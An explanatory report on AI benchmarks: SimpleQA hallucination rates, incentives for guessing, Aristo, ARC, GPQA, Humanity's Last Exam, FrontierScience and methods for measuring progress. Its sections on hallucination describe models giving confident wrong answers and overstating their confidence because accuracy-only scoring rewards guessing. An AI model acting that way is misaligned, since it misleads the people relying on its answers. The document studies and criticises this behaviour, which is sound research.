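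The two small models answered about equally few questions correctly, although o1-mini had reasoning training and GPT-4o-mini did not. Thinking for longer can't recover a fact that the model never learned, but it may help the model detect that it lacks the answer. OpenAI tentatively gives this as the reason o1-mini declined many more questions than GPT-4o-mini. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5, a very large model without o1's kind of reasoning training, scored 62.5%, almost 20 points above o1-preview.

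Wei and colleagues also asked models to state how confident they were in each answer. Answers given with higher confidence were more often right, but all four models tested consistently overstated their confidence. The researchers got a better indication of accuracy by asking the same question 100 times and counting how often the most common answer appeared. For o1-preview, that frequency was roughly equal to the chance that the answer was right.

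### When the less accurate model is more reliable

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two small reasoning models, o4-mini (April 2025) and gpt-5-thinking-mini (August 2025), on SimpleQA. The older model is slightly better on accuracy alone. The lower rows of the table follow from OpenAI's first three figures.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
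| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Correct among attempted | 24 ÷ 99 = 24% | 22 ÷ 48 = 46% |
| Score if an error costs ¼ point | 5.25 | 15.5 |
| Score if an error costs 1 point | −51 | −4 |

The scores assume 100 questions, with one point for a correct answer and none for an abstention. If each wrong answer loses p points, o4-mini scores 24 − 75p and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26p. The scores are equal when p ≈ 0.04, and the newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, scores higher at any larger penalty.

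If each error loses a full point, both models score below zero, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would outscore them. The newer model is far less likely than o4-mini to give a false answer, but it is still unreliable on questions this hard.

This calculation applies a penalty that neither model knew about when answering, and a model might abstain more if it knew. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai et al., 2026) later tested models with the scoring rule written into the question, and the newer model then had higher accuracy than o4-mini. The newer model's two-point deficit under the usual rules therefore seems to have come from abstaining more often, not from knowing less.

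### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues offer a two-part explanation for hallucination. The first concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. A model can learn grammar and spelling from many examples because they follow patterns, but it can't infer a stranger's birthday this way. If the date never appears in the training data, a model that continues "She was born on" will still produce a date, because a date normally comes next.

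To make this precise, the researchers compare writing true statements with a simpler task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Half the statements in the sorting test are valid and half are random errors. The model's own probabilities do the sorting: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The researchers prove that, apart from some correction terms,

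share of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly

The corrections are small when possible errors far outnumber valid answers and the model is well calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match how often things are true. Both conditions usually hold for questions like birthdays, because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one and pretraining pushes a model towards good calibration.

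For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, the theory gives a more concrete estimate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model straight out of pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the number of facts seen only once indicates how many others are missing from the data. This holds even if every statement in the training data is true. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because every capital appears many times in the data.

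Hallucination is not inevitable, because a program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise said "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. Developers also train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements.

Second, this later training works against the scoring of most benchmarks. On an accuracy-only test, a wrong answer and an abstention both earn zero, so any guess that might be right is worth making, even a random birthday with a 1 in 365 chance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but might still score an honest abstention below an answer containing a hallucination. Developers who choose between versions of a model by accuracy will therefore tend to pick the one that guesses.

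Their remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a model is right with probability q and an error costs p points. Answering then earns q − p(1 − q) on average, which is above zero only when

q > p ÷ (1 + p)

If a wrong answer loses one point, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. The threshold rises to 75% for a three-point penalty and 90% for a nine-point one. Exams such as the American SAT once penalised wrong answers to discourage guessing. The researchers want the established benchmarks to adopt such penalties, because a separate hallucination test has little influence while accuracy decides the main rankings.

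Researchers tested a simple check on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. Under ordinary scoring, the check reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers. At zero penalty, where abstaining could not raise a score, the models used the second answer to choose the better of the two.

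### Objections to the incentive argument

Abbott, in *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI*, objects that language models learn to produce fluent text and were never meant to know things or to tell valid statements from invalid ones. He thinks penalizing confident errors is inconsistent with that kind of training. This describes pretraining well, and Kalai and colleagues start from much the same point, but it is less convincing for chat models. OpenAI's two small models abstained on 1% and 52% of the same questions, so further training can evidently change how readily a model guesses.

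*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that most benchmarks penalise models for declining to answer, but also blames the reward models that developers use to score replies during training. If a reward model favours long, confident answers, the model being trained learns to write that way whether or not it is right.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a new scoring rule directly changes what a model learns only if developers also train on the benchmark's questions. Otherwise, it affects only how people compare finished models. Better rankings might still influence what developers build, but more slowly and with less certainty.

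Experiments so far show that accuracy-only tests can favour the less reliable of two systems, but they do not establish how much hallucination comes from scoring. Kalai and colleagues did not test this directly by training two otherwise identical models, one under the old scoring rules and one under the new.

### Error rates with and without search

When models can use search, factual benchmarks test how well they find and read sources instead of what they remember. Search makes SimpleQA much easier, because Wikipedia was one of the sources for about 3,500 of its 4,326 questions. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that some models scored close to 100% on it. The company did not mention search, but those models probably used it, because models answering from memory scored far lower.

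Longer answers give a model more chances to make a mistake. OpenAI tested five of its 2025 reasoning models, with web browsing on, on three sets of prompts that call for detailed factual answers. Average hallucination rates ranged from 0.6% to 5.7%. Comparing these figures with SimpleQA's error rates would not show how much search helps, because SimpleQA's questions were chosen to be hard and these prompts are much more ordinary.

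Search also can't answer every question, because some birthdays are not online and some questions rest on a false assumption. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, three popular chatbots were asked "What does PGGB stand for?" and each gave a different wrong answer. A reliable assistant would have asked for context or said it didn't know.

Even the frontier models of late 2025 were badly overconfident when answering hard questions from memory. In the SimpleQA experiment, all four models scored below zero when each wrong answer lost them three or nine points, unless they used the consistency check. With the three-point penalty, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of a model's attempted answers were right, although its instructions made answering worthwhile only when it was more than 75% sure. The researchers used default settings and did not intend the experiment to rank the models.

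Results from spring 2026 show the same pattern. AA-Omniscience is a test of difficult factual questions from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. According to the commentary site Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 57% of them correctly and had a hallucination rate of 86%. Artificial Analysis calculates that rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. GPT-5.5 therefore gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions (86% of the remaining 43%) and declined to answer about 6%.

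The site overlooks this and concludes that GPT-5.5 gave about 1.5 false answers for every correct one, but the ratio is closer to 0.65. Hallucination rates still differ widely between developers. When the models lacked the right answer, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a wrong one 50% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did so 36% of the time.

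## How did models get from school science to graduate-level questions?

Answering a science question usually requires applying a fact to a new case as well as recalling it. In 2019, the best system scored over 90% on the multiple-choice part of a middle-school science exam. By December 2025, a general-purpose language model had scored 92% on graduate-level questions, but it succeeded only a quarter of the time on longer problems modelled on a scientist's own work. Within another year, the leading models had almost no room left to improve on the graduate-level test.

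### Aristo and the middle-school exam

The Allen Institute for AI began developing Aristo, a question-answering system, in 2014. Aristo's first version scored well below 50% even on multiple-choice questions for fourth-graders, who are nine or ten years old. In 2016, the best AI system scored 59.3% on an eighth-grade science exam. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) reported that Aristo had scored 91.6% on New York State's eighth-grade exam and more than 83% on the twelfth-grade one, which students take at the end of high school.

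One eighth-grade question asks what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts. The correct option is that they move faster. A student has to know that particles move faster at higher temperatures, realise that melting involves heating, and combine the two facts.

Aristo combined eight programs, called solvers, that each tried to answer the question independently. The simplest searched a large collection of text for a sentence that matched the question and one of the options. Others linked several stored facts into a chain. One handled only questions about how more of one thing affects another, using facts such as how a sunscreen with a higher SPF protects the skin for longer.

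Aristo's two most accurate solvers used the language models BERT and RoBERTa, a successor to BERT trained on much more text. For each answer option, the software retrieved relevant sentences and gave them to the model with the question and the option. The model scored each option, and the software chose the one with the highest score. The researchers had trained these models on a general reading test and then on sets of science questions. Aristo was therefore a specialist system, unlike the later chat models, which took harder exams without training aimed at one particular test.

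Aristo also skipped most of the exam. It answered only multiple-choice questions without a diagram, which make up about 25% of the eighth-grade questions. Its score of 91.6% came from getting 109 of 119 such questions right. Another 25% of the exam's questions are multiple choice with a diagram, and the remaining half ask for a written answer, nearly always about a diagram. If Aristo had taken the complete exam and left those questions blank, it would have answered about 23% of all the questions correctly.

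Within that limit, the result held up well. On eighth-grade exams from 2017 to 2019, which were written after the project began, Aristo averaged 93.3%. A version trained on the answer options without the questions got only 38% right, so the options contained few clues to the answers. Aristo still had some blind spots. When the researchers added four wrong options to each question, chosen because they fooled Aristo, its score fell by about 10% even after more training.

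Clark and colleagues examined 30 mistakes by Aristo's RoBERTa solver. In 17 of them, none of the retrieved sentences supported the right answer. One of these 17 questions asked for a difference between an eagle and a pelican, and no sentence in the collection compared the two. In another mistake, Aristo had retrieved several sentences stating that the Moon goes around the Earth in 27.3 days, but it chose 365 days over 30 when asked "about how long" this takes.

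Simple counting was much harder for Aristo than eighth-grade science. In one test question, Daniel picked up a football, dropped it and got the milk, and Aristo had to say how many objects he was holding. It scored 6% on such questions, far below the 25% expected by chance, because it kept answering "three". The researchers had not trained it on counting, and found that it could learn such tests almost perfectly with training. A high exam score was therefore a poor guide to how Aristo would do on other questions an eighth-grader would find easy.

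### School questions chosen to defeat simple programs

School exams contain many questions that a simple program can answer, so a rising score may reflect progress on those alone. The Allen Institute had built a larger set, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), to separate out the difficult questions. ARC has 7,787 multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which examiners had written for students aged roughly 8 to 13 (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018, *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*).

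Two simple programs sorted the questions. The first was a search solver, which looked through 50 billion tokens of web text for a sentence that contained the question and an option. The second measured how strongly the words in the question were associated with the words in each option, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is the probability that two words or phrases appear within ten words of each other, and p(x) × p(y) is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. Suppose "barometer" appears in one stretch of text in 100,000 and "pressure" in one in 1,000. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in one stretch in 100 million. If they appear together in one in a million, the ratio is 100, which indicates a strong association.

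Both programs correctly answered that a barometer measures air pressure, but failed to identify which property of a mineral a person can determine just by looking at it. The answer is lustre, but web pages rarely describe lustre that way, and "mineral" appears unusually often near "hardness", one of the wrong options.

The Challenge Set contains the 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong, and the other 5,197 form the Easy Set. In 2018, the best systems tested scored up to 61% on the Easy Set, but none did significantly better than guessing on the Challenge Set. The main problem was probably that the systems could not pick out the right facts and combine them, rather than that the facts were missing. Clark and colleagues also published 14 million science sentences, and a sample suggested that these contained relevant knowledge for 95% of the Challenge questions.

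Within a few years, even small general-purpose models such as Mistral-7B could answer most of the Challenge questions when the prompt listed the options, as Biderman and colleagues found. College-level science took longer. GPT-3 had done little better than guessing on MMLU's college chemistry questions.

### GPQA: questions that a search engine does not solve

PhD-level experts wrote the science questions in GPQA, which came out in November 2023. Most published scores are for its Diamond subset, which Epoch AI (2024) describes as harder and of higher quality than the rest.

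The "GP" in GPQA stands for "Google-proof". To check the questions, the creators gave them to experts and to skilled people from outside the field, who could use the web. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, the experts got 65% right and the non-experts 34%. With four options per question, people would score about 34% if they knew one answer in eight and guessed the rest. "Google-proof" therefore means that a capable person could rarely find the answer by searching. The relevant facts may still be on the web, or in the text that developers use to train models.

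OpenAI's models give the longest run of scores. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierScience*, supply the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

| Model | Score reported | GPQA score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | November 2023 | 39% | GPQA's creators |
| o1 | September 2024 | 77.3% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 85.7% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 92% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 96.3% | Artificial Analysis |

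The largest rise came between GPT-4 and o1, the first reasoning model in the table. The scores are only roughly comparable because they come from three different testers. Wang and colleagues also don't say whether GPT-4's 39% is for the Diamond questions or a larger set. These differences are too small to explain a rise of more than 50 points, but they could matter for the smaller steps.

Epoch AI's standardised runs provide a check, although they start later. Its scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (55%) and GPT-5 (84.5%) fit the pattern in the table. For October 2026, LLM Reference, a website that collects test results, lists an Epoch AI score of 96.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Epoch AI has no score for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, so it used an updated version from June 2023 when it compared GPT-4 with GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond.

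By 2026, GPQA Diamond could no longer separate the best models. A score of 96.3% means about seven of the 198 questions were wrong. The top three entries on Artificial Analysis's list are within one percentage point of each other, or two questions. Two of them are GPT-6 Astra at different reasoning settings, and it scored slightly lower at "max" than at "xhigh". Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) credits GPQA with "remarkable staying power" but calls it "clearly saturated". Vals AI, a company that tests models, has stopped running it on new ones. The highest score in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* archive is 95.45%, or nine questions wrong, for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

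### Humanity's Last Exam

By 2024, the best models scored above 90% on MMLU, and researchers wanted a broad exam that was much harder. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data for models, built one together. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the exam as 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 people from 50 countries contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

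They selected the questions in four stages:

1. A contributor submitted an original question with a short, checkable answer and a detailed solution.
2. Software gave the question to several leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. A short-answer question had to defeat all of them. A multiple-choice question could go through if one model got it right, since that might have been a lucky guess.
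3. Reviewers with graduate degrees commented on the questions that passed, and contributors improved them.
4. The organisers and expert reviewers chose the final set.

The software recorded more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and the models failed to answer about 13,000 questions correctly. After release, the organisers looked for questions that a model could answer with a search engine but not without one, and removed those that were easy to find online.

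Some of the questions test very specialised knowledge, such as how many paired tendons a small oval bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Others require several steps of reasoning, such as identifying the type of each reaction in a three-step chemical cascade. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options, and about 14% include an image.

Humanity's Last Exam only partly measures science ability. According to *ReThinker* (2026), 45% of the questions without images are mathematics, while biology and medicine together make up 10%. A model could raise its total score substantially by getting better at mathematics alone.

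| Model | Score in early 2025 | Used to filter questions? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | Yes |
| Grok 2 | 3.0% | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6% | No |
| o1 | 8.0% | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 (questions without images) | 8.5% | No |
| o3-mini (questions without images) | 13.4% | No |

Humanity's Last Exam left out questions that models could already answer, which made low scores almost certain. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 submitted questions. If the organisers remove those 60 and test it on the other 40, its score drops from 60% to about zero, although its ability hasn't changed. Models scored slightly above zero on the exam mainly because their answers vary from run to run, so a model sometimes gets a question right on a second try.

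ARC's Challenge Set had shown the same effect on a smaller scale. The search solver scored nearly zero on it because of how the set was built, but its score rose to about chance level when it was given a different collection of text to search.

Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design" and warn against reading much into small changes near zero. Filtering also complicates comparisons between models. On the questions without images, o3-mini scored 13.4% and o1 scored 7.8%. But the filtering had removed questions that o1 could answer and had not used o3-mini, which may explain part of o3-mini's lead.

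The questions were also hard for Grok 2, which scored only 3% even though it had not been used to filter them. The models were badly overconfident too. The researchers asked each model to state its confidence in every answer, and the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy was more than 70 percentage points for all of them.

Scores then rose quickly. *ReThinker* reports about 25% for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. *Watson & Holmes* (February 2026) puts the top score on the public leaderboard at about 38%. The leading score therefore nearly tripled in about a year, from o3-mini's 13.4%. This rise is too large to be random variation, and the later models were not used in the original filter. The test's creators had considered an even faster rise plausible, with a model passing 50% by the end of 2025.

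The highest achievable score is also uncertain, because in an audit of the public questions, experts disagreed with about 15% of the official answers.

### Problems closer to research

GPQA and most of Humanity's Last Exam follow what Epoch AI calls a familiar recipe. The tasks use only text, the answers are easy to mark, and a human expert can do each task in a few hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI argued that this recipe was obsolete and that new tests would have to drop at least one of these features. OpenAI published FrontierScience in January 2026. Half of it follows the recipe, and the other half has answers that are not easy to mark.

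The first half consists of Olympiad questions, which 42 former medallists and national team coaches wrote in the style of the international science competitions for school students. In one, two masses orbit each other, and the model must work out where a third could stay still relative to them. The answer is a short algebraic expression. In another, a drug that blocks an enzyme changes the length of the RNA a cell makes from a gene, and the model is also told what happens when a second drug is added. It must identify the process that mainly controls the change, which it can do in a phrase.

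The second half consists of Research questions, which 45 doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and professors wrote about their own fields. Each question represents part of a research project and should take a person at least three to five hours. For example, one asks how changing certain nitrogen atoms in a nickel-containing dye affects its electronic structure, colour and reactivity, and how chemists can make the change.

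Such questions have no single correct answer, so each comes with a mark scheme worth ten points. In the dye problem, an answer gets one point for explaining why traditional methods give chemists little control over those nitrogen atoms, or half a point if it mentions limitations without being specific. GPT-5 marks the answers, and seven points or more counts as a success. The researchers published 100 Olympiad and 60 Research questions and kept the others private so that they could check later whether models had seen the published ones in training.

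Wang and colleagues tested nine models without web access. GPT-5.2 did best overall, scoring 77% on the Olympiad questions and 25% on the Research questions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% on the Olympiad questions, and GPT-5 also scored 25% on the Research questions.

More reasoning improved GPT-5.2's scores but did not close the gap between the Olympiad and Research questions. Between its lowest and highest reasoning settings, its score rose from 67.5% to 77.1% on the Olympiad questions and from 18% to 25% on the Research questions. OpenAI's older o3 scored slightly lower on the Research questions at its high setting than at its medium one.

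The two percentages use different measures of success. A model that earned six points out of ten on every Research question would score 0%, while one that earned seven on every question would score 100%, so the 25% does not mean that GPT-5.2 did only a quarter of the work correctly. Wang and colleagues also expect some noise in the marking, because a mark scheme is less objective than a single numerical answer and depends on the model that applies it. They did not have people take the test, so there is no human score for comparison.

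The question writers tried their questions on OpenAI's internal models and changed or dropped those the models handled well. As with Humanity's Last Exam, this filtering lowered some scores, so the researchers expect the test to be harder for those models than for others. GPT-5.2 still came first, although its lead over Gemini 3 Pro on the Olympiad questions might have been larger without the filter.

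CritPt, a physics test from 2025, uses challenges that physicists build from unpublished research questions. It includes intermediate checkpoints with answers that software can verify. This makes the marking more objective than FrontierScience's, but it excludes problems where a good answer is mostly explanation. FrontierScience also covers chemistry and biology. According to Artificial Analysis, CritPt's first version has 71 challenges. A revised version has 70 and lets models run code on an isolated computer, so its scores also depend on how well a model uses that tool.

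### Which kinds of question improved slowest?

Scores on research-style problems improved slowest in late 2025, judging by the few models tested on both GPQA and FrontierScience. OpenAI's reported GPQA score rose from 85.7% for GPT-5 in August to 92% for GPT-5.2 in December. Both models scored 25% on FrontierScience's Research questions, and GPT-5.1, released between them, scored lower. These results cover only four months, and with 60 questions a small improvement could easily go undetected. Still, the lack of improvement is striking because scores on the Research questions had far more room to rise.

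Progress on questions with pictures has also lagged. Aristo's developers left diagrams out in 2019, and FrontierScience, more than six years later, still used only text. Epoch AI judges that models reason less well about images and space than about text, though they are improving quickly. Its staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then asked models which step in the instructions first uses each part. The best models scored around 40%. The test was informal, but reading a scientific diagram similarly requires matching labelled parts in one picture to those in another.

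*ScienceArena* (2026) brings figures back into science exams. It uses illustrated problems from thirteen public competitions in physics, chemistry and biology, including the 2025 and 2026 international physics and chemistry Olympiads, and keeps the original figures. The problems have several connected parts, and models get credit for correct steps. The strongest of the fourteen models tested scored high enough to win medals on several of the exams. Former medallists who studied the answers found that models often misread a figure, got a chemical structure wrong or lost track of a long problem. Models seldom failed for lack of scientific vocabulary.

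Scores by subject depend more on the test and the model. These are early results on Humanity's Last Exam, for questions without images:

| Subject | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.3% | 7.4% | 18.6% |
| Physics | 1.5% | 6.9% | 15.3% |
| Biology and medicine | 5.0% | 8.1% | 10.0% |
| Chemistry | 2.0% | 10.0% | 9.0% |

GPT-4o's highest scores were in biology and medicine, but o3-mini's advantage over it was much larger in mathematics and physics. That would make sense if longer reasoning helps more with calculation than with recalling obscure facts. But the scores are so low that a few questions could change the order of the subjects.

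How well models do in chemistry seems to depend on the form of the questions. On FrontierScience, models did better in chemistry than in physics or biology, in both halves of the test. *ScienceArena* found the opposite and names chemistry as one of the main remaining weaknesses. FrontierScience presents molecules in words and formulas, while ScienceArena's competition papers also use figures, and models often got molecular structures wrong on those papers. Models may therefore struggle more with reading and reproducing molecular structures than with chemical knowledge.

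## How can the speed of improvement be measured when the tests keep running out?

The full version of o1 came out 21 months after GPT-4. It scored about 5 points higher on MMLU, where there was little room left to improve, and about 38 points higher on GPQA. The measured improvement therefore depends heavily on the test.

Researchers need a way to compare gains on different tests. They can convert the scores on a single test into a fairer unit, or use a statistical model to place many tests on one long scale. Either way, the measured speed depends on which gains they decide to count as equal.

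### Points, errors and odds

The simplest measure is the percentage-point gain, the new score minus the old one. Epoch AI used it to compare GPT-4's advance over GPT-3 with GPT-5's advance over GPT-4, but cautioned that a 5-point gain from 90% to 95% is arguably harder, and matters more, than one from 50% to 55%.

The share of errors removed is the fall in the error rate divided by the old error rate. Raising accuracy from 90% to 95% halves the number of wrong answers, while raising it from 50% to 55% removes only a tenth of them. This measure is useful to someone who checks a model's work, because it relates directly to how many mistakes are left. But it ignores the marks a model can get by guessing.

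Chance-corrected odds allow for guessing as well:

chance-corrected odds = (p − c) ÷ (1 − p)

Here p is the score and c is the chance level. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Its score is then k + (1 − k)c, and putting that into the formula gives k ÷ (1 − k), the ratio of questions it knows to questions it doesn't. A model at chance level has odds of 0, and the odds grow without limit as the score approaches 100%. Real models can often rule out one or two options without knowing the answer, so k is only a rough guide to what they know.

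GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, where the chance level is 25%. Corrected for guessing, its odds of knowing an answer were (0.439 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.439) = 0.34, or about one known question for every three unknown ones. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, which gives odds of 0.614 ÷ 0.136 = 4.5. The odds grew about 13-fold in the 34 months between the two releases, or 2.5-fold per year (13.4^(12/34)).

| | GPT-3 to GPT-4 on MMLU | GPT-4 to o1 on MMLU | GPT-4 to o1 on GPQA |
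|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 43.9% to 86.4% | 86.4% to 91.8% | 39% to 77.3% |
| Time between releases | 34 months | 21 months | 21 months |
| Points gained | 42.5 | 5.4 | 38.3 |
| Errors removed | 76% | 40% | 63% |
| Growth in odds | 13-fold | 1.8-fold | 10-fold |
| Growth in odds per year | 2.5-fold | 1.4-fold | 3.7-fold |

Progress on MMLU slowed from 15 points a year to 3 after GPT-4. Yet the last 5.4 points removed about 40% of the remaining errors, a substantial improvement for anyone relying on the answers. The odds of a correct answer are a fairer measure than points, but they still give different rates of improvement for the two tests. On MMLU, the odds grew 2.5-fold a year before GPT-4 and 1.4-fold a year afterward, while on GPQA they grew 3.7-fold a year over the same 21 months.

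The GPQA rate is also less certain than the MMLU rate, because different testers ran the two models, possibly on different sets of questions, and only o1 was a reasoning model. The rate depends on the starting date too. Counting from June 2023, the date of the GPT-4 version that Epoch AI used for GPQA Diamond, shortens the interval to 18 months and raises the yearly growth in odds to 4.7-fold.

Near the chance level, a small change in a score has a large effect on the odds. If GPT-4 had scored 36% instead of 39%, the gain to o1 would have been 41 points instead of 38, but the odds would have grown 13-fold (5.6-fold a year, counted from June 2023) instead of 10-fold.

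### Sampling error and faulty questions

A difference of 3 points on GPQA Diamond can easily be luck. The 198 questions are a sample of all the similar questions that experts could have written, and another sample would have suited some models better and others worse. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

On a test of 198 questions, the standard error is about 3.6 points at a score of 50% and 2.1 points at 90%. The underlying score lies within two standard errors of the measured score about 95% of the time, so a measured score of 90% is consistent with anything from about 86% to 94%. MMLU's test set has 14,079 questions, which reduces the standard error of GPT-4's score to 0.3 points. The 5.4-point gain from GPT-4 to o1 is therefore far too large to be sampling luck, even though it looks small.

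When two models answer the same questions, an easy or hard selection tends to raise or lower both scores, so the difference between them is usually a little more certain than these figures suggest. Averaging over many runs doesn't remove the uncertainty from having only 198 questions.

Converting scores to odds magnifies sampling error when the scores are near 100%. After correcting for guessing, a score of 90% on a four-option test gives odds of 6.5, but a score one standard error lower gives 5.2 and one standard error higher gives 8.5. A yearly growth rate calculated from two such scores could therefore be far off.

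Faulty questions cause a different problem, which a longer test wouldn't solve. If a question's official answer is wrong, a correct answer gets no mark, so even a model that answered every question correctly would score below 100%. The share of faulty questions varies between tests. Suppose 5% of MMLU's questions had wrong official answers. The real ceiling would be about 95%, and GPT-4 would have had only 8.6 points left to gain. By gaining 5.4 of them, o1 would have removed 63% of the avoidable errors, compared with 40% of all errors. Measured against the lower ceiling, its odds would have grown 2.9-fold instead of 1.8-fold. Part of the apparent slowdown on MMLU may therefore come from its faulty questions.

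### How can one scale cover many tests?

Changing the unit cannot help when every model of interest scores close to 0% or 100%. Epoch AI collected the results below on three mathematics tests. GSM8K contains school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME contains practice papers for a competition for strong school students, and FrontierMath contains much harder problems, some close to research level.

| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
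|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 17% | – | – |
| Llama 2-70B | 70% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | – |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | – | 6% | 0% |
| o1-preview | – | 31% | – |
| o3-mini, high effort | – | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5, high effort | – | 91% | 27% |

GSM8K clearly separates the two Llama 2 models, which Meta released in 2023, but GPT-4 had nearly reached its ceiling. GPT-4 and GPT-4o both scored close to zero on the mock AIME, which became informative only with the reasoning models. By the time GPT-5 was close to the mock AIME's ceiling, scores on FrontierMath could still rise a lot. Each test measures only part of the improvement, so results from different tests have to be linked to measure the whole.

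Item response theory is a statistical model that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions on one common scale. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, it comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who took different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a similar method to AI models. They work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory. Because results for individual questions are often unavailable, they treated each whole benchmark as if it were a single question with a partial score:

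expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. As capability rises, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve that is flat near 0% and 100% and steep in the middle. Epoch AI compares this to chess, where players and puzzles can have ratings on the same scale.

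The slope describes how spread out the questions are in difficulty. If all the questions on a test are about equally hard, a model that can answer a few of them will soon be able to answer most, so the score rises steeply. Rearranging the formula shows the effect on the odds:

score ÷ (1 − score) = e^(α(C − D))

A gain of half a unit in capability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.6 on a test with a slope of 1, but by 7.4 on a test with a slope of 4. Different slopes may partly explain why the odds rose so much more on GPQA than on MMLU from GPT-4 to o1. Training in reasoning probably also helped o1 more with GPQA's questions.

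Capability, difficulty and slope are all unknown at the start, and only the scores are known. Models that have taken more than one test provide the link. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1:

1. Model A scores 50% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. Its capability equals the easy test's difficulty and is 2 units below the hard test's, so the hard test is 2 units more difficult.
2. Model B takes only the easy test and scores 27%, which puts it 1 unit below that test's difficulty.
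3. Model C takes only the hard test and scores 50%, which puts it level with that test's difficulty.
4. Model C is therefore 3 units more capable than model B, although the two never took the same test.

Without model A, the gap between B and C could be any size. In practice the slopes are unknown too, so researchers need many shared models whose scores are not too close to 0% or 100%. GPT-4's 92% on GSM8K and 1% on the mock AIME link those two tests only loosely, because both scores are on the flat parts of the curve. Tests of intermediate difficulty provide better links.

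Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Their software started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them all together to reduce the squared differences between expected and actual scores. A mild penalty discouraged extreme values. The method did not use release dates or training compute, so it did not force capability to rise over time.

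Scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, so every expected score stays the same. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes also leaves the expected scores unchanged. The researchers therefore fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. One unit is the gain in capability that multiplies a model's odds on WinoGrande by about 2.7.

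On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, o1 2.28, o3 2.51 and GPT-5 2.65. Among models that were the most capable at their release, capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. This yearly gain is about the same as the gap between GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, and GPT-5.

The yearly figure comes from a line fitted through all the record-setting models, so the rate between two particular models can differ from it. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, capability rose by 1.05 units in 29 months, or only 0.43 a year. GPT-4 is an unusually high starting point, because no other model in Epoch AI's published estimates overtook it for almost a year.

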